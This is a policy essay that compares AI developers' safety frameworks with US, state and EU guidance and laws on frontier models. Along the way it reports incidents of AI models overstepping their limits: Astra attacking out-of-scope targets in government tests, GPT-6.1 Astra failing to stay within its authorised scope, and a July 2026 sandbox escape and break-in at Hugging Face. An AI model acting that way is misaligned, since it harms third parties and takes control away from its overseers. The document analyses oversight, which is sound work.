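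Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, so it treated the model as having crossed it. Nine months later, it found the research threshold hard to rule out for Opus 4.6, but treated that model as being below it. Anthropic can argue that it did reach a conclusion this time, despite the difficulty. But its policy put the burden of proof on the company, and an assessment that Anthropic itself considered too subjective is a weak way to meet that burden.

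The practical difference may have been small, because Anthropic already had its ASL-3 security in place and the sabotage report covered much of what an affirmative case would have covered. But a poor affirmative case would arguably have breached the policy, which required the case to explain how Anthropic had mitigated the risks. The policy attached no consequence to a poor sabotage report, which Anthropic had promised at a product launch.

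Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer required an affirmative case at this level. Anthropic's Risk Reports now include an argument about sabotage, so the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 looks more like a trial of the approach Anthropic was about to adopt than an evasion. Because of the change, Anthropic never had to apply the old requirement to a model it had found to be over the threshold.

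### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber rating

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber ability in February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It did so as a precaution, as Anthropic had with Opus 4. It rated a model Critical about seven months later.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if, with suitable tools, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

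On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyber ability. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, which it had not given any model for cyber ability before, and it began releasing Astra two days later.

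OpenAI limited the release mainly by restricting what the model would do for most users. Selected organisations got Astra first, but OpenAI planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers "over the coming days", according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

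It's hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its framework. The April 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In early August OpenAI had not yet rated the model Critical, so a partial pause was probably enough, and arguably more than the framework required. By September the rule clearly applied, so releasing the model was consistent with it only if OpenAI had specified those safeguards and controls by then.

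OpenAI may have met the Critical standard for Astra's safeguards. It had introduced new monitoring in August and restricted who could use the most dangerous abilities. But the April 2025 framework left the Critical standard to be written later, and OpenAI appears not to have published its replacement, so outsiders can't compare Astra's safeguards with the standard.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that the concern about Astra was justified. In a simulation, a pre-release version attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These were supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other systems depend on.

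The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the figure does not apply to the product customers use. But nobody had asked the model to carry out these attacks. Refusing dangerous requests is a good safeguard against malicious customers, but it is much less useful if the model starts an attack during a harmless task.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

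This reason concerns the model's alignment, while the framework's ratings mainly concern ability. The Critical cyber rating can't explain the decision by itself, because OpenAI had released the original Astra with the same rating a few weeks earlier. OpenAI seems to have judged that the newer model was worse at keeping to its instructions, or that the summer's incidents had made such behaviour unacceptable.

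The framework could still have played a part. It requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's advisers could reasonably have decided that a model with Critical cyber ability does not meet this requirement if it ignores the limits of its task. But the reported reason is the test results, with no mention of a new threshold or a finding under the framework. Most likely, OpenAI based its decision on the alignment tests, and the framework at most supported it. This conclusion is tentative because it relies on one newspaper's report.

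If that explanation is right, the clearest case of a company holding back a finished model had little to do with capability thresholds. That would reflect well on OpenAI's judgement in September 2026 but less well on its framework, because a company can abandon an informal standard more easily than a published rule. By 17 November, OpenAI had launched a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a headline on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

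### Anthropic's automated research threshold

Anthropic disclosed its most recent threshold finding in its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public in the United States. A company can face legal claims if its S-1 misleads investors, so changes in the wording deserve attention.

Zinner quotes three versions of the same passage. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven progress. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

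Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a Gizmodo article, describes the same change between the second and third versions. UA.News also confirms that no current model had the designation on 2 November.

The finding is compatible with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, in which Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The system card concerns one model, whereas the filing concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. Anthropic also wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, the other way to meet the threshold.

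METR had published its assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic five days before the finding, based on internal data from mid-August to late October and interviews with staff. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

METR concluded that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that. This is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. The range of uncertainty was wide, at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

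To meet the threshold, AI must also account for a substantial part of the increase. METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, and its researchers' best guess was that AI caused most of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* gives two reasons why METR might have overstated the effect. The gains might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and not extend to messier work. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figures look better by comparison.

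In August, Anthropic had been fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up came mostly from factors other than AI, although it thought AI had become a key reason the faster trend continued. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report, wrote in November that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic reached a similar finding five days later, but did not say that the acceleration had already happened.

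Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration because much of the evidence comes from models Anthropic hasn't released. thezvi points out that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace. With public models alone, a reader could still argue that one unusually capable model had raised the scores and that the underlying trend had not changed.

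### What Anthropic did after the finding

The policy's plans for this threshold cover logging, security research, alignment tests and the search for jailbreaks, but it's not clear what Anthropic changed because of the finding. In the filing of 10 November, it was still "evaluating the implications". The Financial Times reported a week later that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Neither Techkoll nor Playtech.ro identifies any new safeguard. Some of the planned work, including the automated search for jailbreaks, had begun before the finding.

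Anthropic did not have to pause because it had removed its promise to do so about nine months before the promise would have mattered most. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls that promise a "binary trigger". California's proposed limits on recursive self-improvement could one day restrict such work by law, but they were not yet law.

The current policy requires a delay only in narrow circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument for safety. Anthropic does not appear to think it has such a lead. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company told investors that it would lose to rivals if it did not use AI to build better AI. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own initiative, but would slow down only if the rest of the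 industry did too.

The finding could still affect the next Risk Report, but the rule on external review of heavily redacted reports applies only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. A finding based on future models may not meet that condition, since Anthropic hasn't said that any existing model has crossed the threshold. A forecast can therefore lead the company to act earlier without triggering some of the policy's firmer duties.

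Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, gave the company's fullest public explanation on 5 November, before the finding. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report within weeks on the company's progress, its position under the policy, and new safety and security measures (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

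McCandlish also defended the redactions in METR's report. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable concern if the details are specific enough for other developers to copy. But the redactions also mean that the public has to take the evidence for an important finding largely on trust, and that the company with the most to gain from secrecy decides how much to reveal.

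Anthropic warned in its filing that as AI does more of its research, the company "may lose visibility" over processes that people could then find difficult to understand or control. It did not expect that it could safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. In their letter to investors, the founders accepted that safe development might require slower progress.

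### The public statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of prominent critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests.

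At least 80 people had signed the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants AI development to slow down, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of speeding it up. The group's breadth makes it harder to dismiss the statement as one faction's view, although some signatories run their own AI companies.

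The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute promoted the statement. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said that Anthropic's leaders warn in public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that self-improvement is the company's "competitive advantage". Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment.

Tegmark's charge has some support in the filing. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. A prospectus has to cover both a company's advantages and its risks, so including both is not dishonest. The problem is that they have the same source, so the more Anthropic's business plan succeeds, the further the company goes past its own threshold.

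Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but the accusation that it did so "quietly" is only partly fair. In February, the company published its reasons for removing the commitment to pause, together with the new policy. It was quieter about its November finding. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The critics also object to Anthropic's growing power. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would choose a majority of the board. New investors would therefore have little chance of forcing Anthropic to go faster, which could protect its safety work from commercial pressure, but they would also have little chance of making it slow down.

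## What government guidelines and laws ask for, compared with the frameworks

Anthropic's new shareholders may have little chance of making it slow down, but a government could order it to. So far, governments have mostly given advice that companies can ignore, or passed laws that require companies to write, publish and follow their own safety rules.

### Guidance from NIST and the UK government

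The US standards institute, NIST, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, eight months before Anthropic's first policy. NIST wrote it for any organisation that builds or uses AI, whether a bank or a frontier developer, so it covers bias and privacy as well as physical danger. It sets out four functions for an organisation: govern (assign responsibility for risk), map (work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), measure (test for the risks and track them) and manage (decide which risks to deal with first and how).

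NIST's guidance lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so a frontier developer could follow all of it without setting any capability thresholds. But NIST is firmer than several company frameworks about stopping. If a system poses an unacceptable risk, including a catastrophic one, NIST advises the organisation to halt development and deployment safely until it can manage that risk.

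NIST's guidance on misuse is closer to the companies' frameworks. The agency's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), issued *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* as a draft in July 2024 and revised it in January 2025. Its seven objectives are for developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan for that risk, guard against theft of the model, measure the risk, address it before release, respond to misuse afterwards, and be open about what they have done.

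These objectives follow much the same stages as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, but each developer has to choose its own thresholds and safeguards. The guidance concerns people who misuse models, so it is less useful for dealing with a model that breaks out of a test by itself, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026.

The UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. It describes nine kinds of practice, including model testing, protection of weights, ways for outsiders to report weaknesses, labels for AI-generated material, and checks on training data. The first is "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer sets thresholds in advance, prepares safeguards for each one, and gets ready to pause if the safeguards aren't in place. Anthropic had published essentially this kind of policy the month before.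 The government presented the practices as emerging ideas and did not require any company to adopt them.

### Early access for the US government

American policy on frontier models became more specific after Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine bills, codes and proposals on frontier AI. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process in which companies would release models only "after they've been proven safe".

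The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days. The order is still more definite on this point than the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of which sets a fixed period for government testing before release. CAISI also has agreements to test models from all three companies, and from Microsoft and xAI, before release.

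It is hard to say what the government does with this access because it did not publish the details with the order. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocates asked Trump to release the voluntary framework for reviewing models and develop it openly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do publish the rules they say they follow.

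The government can be more forceful when it uses older powers. According to CSIS, on 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The order did not depend on any safety framework.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord fits on one page, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing".

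The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
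- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

On paper, some of this goes further than the companies' frameworks. The first layer applies during training, a period for which Anthropic's policy sets no schedule for tests, and it covers the kind of unintended break-in that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer. The third layer covers whether the controls work, whereas Anthropic's annual outside review only covers whether the company followed its own procedures. OpenAI already has a board safety committee, so the fourth layer probably changes less there.

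But the accord has no thresholds, deadlines or penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify how to test a model. Two companies could hire auditors who examine quite different things and both honour the agreement. The signatories plan to meet regularly to develop standards, so the details may come later, but the companies would again write them. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from the conservative news site The Western Journal, quotes a passage in which the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

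### Laws that require a plan

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have put some of these steps into law, mostly by requiring companies to have a safety framework. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) analysed this kind of law, which requires companies to study their own risks, write a plan to control them, and carry out the plan. Food safety rules often work this way, requiring processors to find the points where food could become contaminated and decide how to monitor them. A government can instead order a factory to install a particular filter, or limit the pollution that leaves its chimney.

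Coglianese and Lazer concluded that the approach can work well when firms differ a lot and when the regulator can't easily measure the result it wants. Results are clearly hard to measure in frontier AI, since an inspector can measure smoke but not the probability that a model will help someone start a pandemic. It is less clear that the firms differ enough, because only a few companies train frontier models and their methods are fairly similar.

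They also found that disagreement about what counts as good management creates a difficulty. A regulator can easily check that a plan exists, but judging whether the plan is good takes much of the expertise that the regulator lacked in the first place.

### Who California's law covers

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an AI law archive's unofficial copy of the text, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later training, such as reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

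CSIS found three models above SB 53's computing threshold in public estimates from May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because those estimates are uncertain and the law applies from the start of training. Anthropic has no model on that list, but it has published a framework to comply with the law.

The thresholds could miss a small company with a very capable model. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he objected that smaller models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered. He later signed SB 53, which has the same weakness. The legislature acknowledged in that bill that it might need another law for smaller developers.

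SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers the fifty casualties or billion dollars in damage described earlier only if the model contributes in one of three ways. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight. An attack by a skilled hacker who uses a model as an assistant may therefore fall outside the definition, although OpenAI's framework treats such help as a reason for stronger protection.

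The definition is stricter than some frameworks in deciding whether a model adds to a risk. It discounts information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if the existing source is something "other than a foundation model". A company therefore can't dismiss its model's dangerous answers because a rival's model gives them too. Under its own framework, however, Google DeepMind may take rivals' models into account when it assesses a risk.

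### What companies must publish in California

In its framework, a large frontier developer must describe its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, incident response, internal governance, and risks from internal use, such as models that get around oversight. The developer must also explain how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

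Most of California's ten topics overlap with the nine elements that METR found in voluntary frameworks. The law gives more attention to internal use and incident response than several of the frameworks do. But METR's list includes conditions for halting deployment and development, and California's doesn't, so a company can comply with the law without saying what would make it halt either one.

The law also requires only that a company describe its approach. It doesn't set a minimum standard for most of the ten topics, so a company that rarely uses outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so.

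A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can contain all of this, so companies that already publish detailed cards may not have to do much more.

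California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential. Anthropic's policy makes more of this information public, but only for models it considers significantly riskier than those it has already analysed.

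### The duty to follow the framework

SB 53 makes it a civil violation for a large developer to break its own framework, whereas a company that misses an evaluation under a purely voluntary framework might only be embarrassed. The law also bans a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

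The duty is only as demanding as the text the company wrote. If a company promises in its framework to run a test every six months, the state can check whether it did. If it promises to reduce a risk "sufficiently", as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework, the state would have to show that the company's judgement was wrong by its own loose standard. A cautious lawyer would probably advise a company to prefer the vaguer kind of promise.

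Under SB 53, a company can change its framework without the state's permission, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The public may therefore not know about a change for up to a month. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on timing, because it requires the new text to be public by the day it takes effect.

Companies may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

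### Incidents and penalties in California

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The term covers fewer events than a reader might expect. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring it out.

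It's unclear whether these rules required OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the worst incident of its kind so far. As far as public accounts show, nobody was hurt. The exception for tests of deception may not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber abilities, but escaping from a sandbox is not necessarily deception.

OpenAI's later disclosure rules are broader, because the company promises to publish cases of misaligned behaviour even if nobody was harmed. California's deadline is legally binding, but the reports go to officials and are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year from 1 January 2027.

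A company that breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document, misleads the public or fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% after that, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It would also have required annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours.

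SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who makes a report. Anthropic's channel for suspected breaches of its policy is open to more of its staff, but an employee would need a law such as SB 53 to sue over retaliation.

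### How close the law is to what companies proposed

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the legislature finds that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", although not all of them reported enough. Supporters of tougher rules lost several arguments over the bill. For example, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 but removed it before the final version.

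Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which it published while legislators were discussing these bills, has much the same structure as the final law. Anthropic proposed that large developers publish and follow a framework, release a system card with each new model, protect whistleblowers, and face civil penalties for material violations.

California's SB 53 goes further than Anthropic's proposal in some respects. It requires companies to report incidents and regularly summarize risks from internal use, which the proposal does not. The proposal would also have given companies 30 days to correct a violation, while SB 53 has no such grace period. Anthropic still endorsed SB 53. CSIS says these laws and proposals are similar largely because the same companies, academics and campaigners helped write all of them. That may have produced rules that companies can follow, but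 it also helps explain why the laws require little that the leading developers weren't already doing.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments removed coverage of some smaller models, a requirement for outside evaluation and protections for whistleblowers, and they adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

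New York still sets stricter deadlines, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) considered the remaining differences meaningful but minor compared with the "overwhelming convergence" of the two laws, in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

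Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to use an outside evaluator, a provision the other two states dropped, and it places duties on the evaluators as well. Otherwise it resembles California's law, with the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for incidents. A company that operates in all three states will probably find it easiest to write one framework that meets the strictest rule on each point, so the Illinois law could affect how companies behave elsewhere.

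### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws. Its strictest duties begin at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European AI Office can add a smaller model if it poses a systemic risk. In May 2026, CSIS counted around fifteen models between the two thresholds.

The Act requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. This goes further than requiring a company to publish a plan, because the company must also reduce the risks. But the Act gives little detail on how to do this. The voluntary code of practice supplies that detail, and it too requires signatories to write a safety and security framework.

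The EU also covers more kinds of harm. Companies must consider large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which no American state law on frontier models includes. The deadlines for reporting an incident depend on its type:

| Serious incident under the EU code | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
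| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

An incident like the break-in at Hugging Face could plausibly count as a serious cybersecurity breach under this code even if nobody was injured.

The code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company can't find suitable experts. Industry representatives argued that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group that drafted the code's technical measures on risk, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for similar models could apply widely, since most new models resemble an earlier one in some way.

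Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

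### The "trust but verify" argument

Supporters of California's approach call it "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047. In the report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the history of consumer products and energy to argue that government should draw on industry's expertise but have independent ways to check companies' safety claims.

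*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), develops the argument for SB 53. If policymakers write detailed rules now, the rules may suit last year's models and be hard to undo, but if they wait for proof, someone may get hurt first. Companies have much of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence. The disclosures should then help the state write better rules.

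The argument is persuasive when applied to detailed technical rules. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated research several times this year, and a legislature could hardly have kept up. The American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours light regulation, makes a similar case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

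SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. It doesn't give officials the power to test models, and it doesn't require outside testing. Companies write the summaries that the Office of Emergency Services receives. If a company's assessment is honest but wrong, the state has no obvious way to find out. Ziosi and her co-authors describe the law as a first step and accept that California must improve its ability to evaluate models, ensure it learns of serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

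Some of the people who developed the idea now work for organisations it affects. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped write the 2026 one, has moved to Anthropic, and another co-author has joined the Office of Emergency Services. This is another sign that few people write the rules, both in companies and in government. Both had finished their work on the Carnegie report before they moved, and their new jobs don't change the merits of their arguments.

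California's government may already want more than this approach offers. Eight days after the Carnegie report came out, a state report recommended that "the state, not companies themselves" set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary account of best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

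Anthropic's voluntary policy does not cover everything in its compliance framework. The framework addresses cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, but the current policy sets no thresholds for them. The framework also covers incident response, which has no section in the policy. The policy goes further on automated research and on what the whole industry should do, so a reader who wants to know how Anthropic handles severe risks has to read both.

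The split probably matters in court too. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow "its own frontier AI framework". That phrase seems more likely to mean only the document written for the law. If so, Anthropic could break a promise in its voluntary policy without violating this duty. It would still have to avoid misleading statements in either document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

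When Anthropic released its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would ensure that companies' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it dropped its commitment to pause. This didn't contradict its argument, which was only about transparency, but it shows how little of the older policy the law protected. SB 53 required Anthropic to keep publishing a framework, but didn't require any framework to include a commitment to pause.

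There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents. If every ambitious goal could lead to a fine, a company would set fewer of them, and the public would lose the information in Anthropic's Roadmap and its recommendations to the industry. But this arrangement puts the most demanding promises in the document that is easiest to change. OpenAI also has two documents, but it says they describe its practices together, which might make it harder to argue that only one of them counts.

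### The stages compared

The table's last column shows which source asks for more at each stage, whether or not anyone can enforce it. "Frameworks" means the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Stage | Company frameworks | Guidelines | Laws | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Google DeepMind compares new versions with the last one it assessed; Anthropic has no schedule | Accord: monitor abilities and alignment throughout | SB 53: describe thresholds and how the company assesses them | The accord in scope, Google DeepMind in detail |
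| Protection of weights | Lists of controls, or RAND security levels | NIST: manage the risk of theft | SB 53: describe security practices; EU: keep the model secure | Frameworks |
| Internal deployment | Google DeepMind reviews some high-risk uses first; Anthropic publishes some analyses afterwards | No separate approval step | SB 53: regular confidential summaries to the state | Google DeepMind on approval, SB 53 on reporting |
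| Release | Risk must be acceptable in the company's judgement | June order: 30 days of early government access | SB 53: publish a transparency report; EU: assess and reduce risks | Frameworks in the US, the law in the EU |
| Outside assessment | Mostly the company's choice | Accord: an external auditor or evaluator | California: disclose any use; Illinois: compulsory; EU code: compulsory with exceptions | Illinois |
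| Monitoring after release | Classifiers, account bans and bug bounties | NIST: look for misuse and respond | Few technical details | Frameworks |
| Incident reports | OpenAI has public deadlines outside its framework; Anthropic's policy has none | Accord: no deadline | 24 hours to 15 days, depending on place and severity | Laws on enforcement, OpenAI on openness |
| Withdrawal | No rule | NIST: stop if the risk is unacceptable | SB 53: no power to order it; EU: the Commission can | The EU |

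## Why companies work from their own protocols

An American developer's own framework is stricter than the law at several stages of a model's life. That helps explain why staff work mainly from the framework, but weak laws can't be the whole reason, because companies wrote the first frameworks before any of these laws existed. Companies and their critics offer six other explanations, which overlap and aren't equally convincing.

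### Knowledge inside the company

A company's staff can test a model months before anyone outside knows it exists. They know how they trained it and can study versions that customers never get. Legislators usually learn about a new ability when the model comes out. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji et al., 2025) observes that new capabilities reach the public faster than policymakers can react.

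One comparison covered five American proposals for governing advanced AI. In OpenAI's 2023 proposal, the company's own teams did most of the work, including research into risks, filtering of training data and monitoring after release. Outsiders helped to test the models, and OpenAI shared a deployment board with Microsoft. Three civil society groups trusted companies much less. They wanted independent auditors to have full access to a company's data and to the interface through which other software uses its models.

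Outsiders know less partly because companies decide what to show them. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang writes in The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* that Anthropic recently gave six external researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees. If a company can grant that access voluntarily, a law could presumably require it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that the companies have the deepest expertise and that it should inform federal rules, but argues that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them".

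A company's knowledge of its own models doesn't always settle the hard cases. Even with full access to its models, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the biological risk was high.

### Speed of revision

Companies can revise a framework much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, as Anthropic's five versions between February and July 2026 show. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he thinks this flexibility matters because he found binding commitments harder to get right than he had expected. If a company binds itself to a measure that turns out to do little for safety, staff may satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose. A bad rule can also take the people who care most about safety away from more useful work, because they often do much of the work of complying with it.

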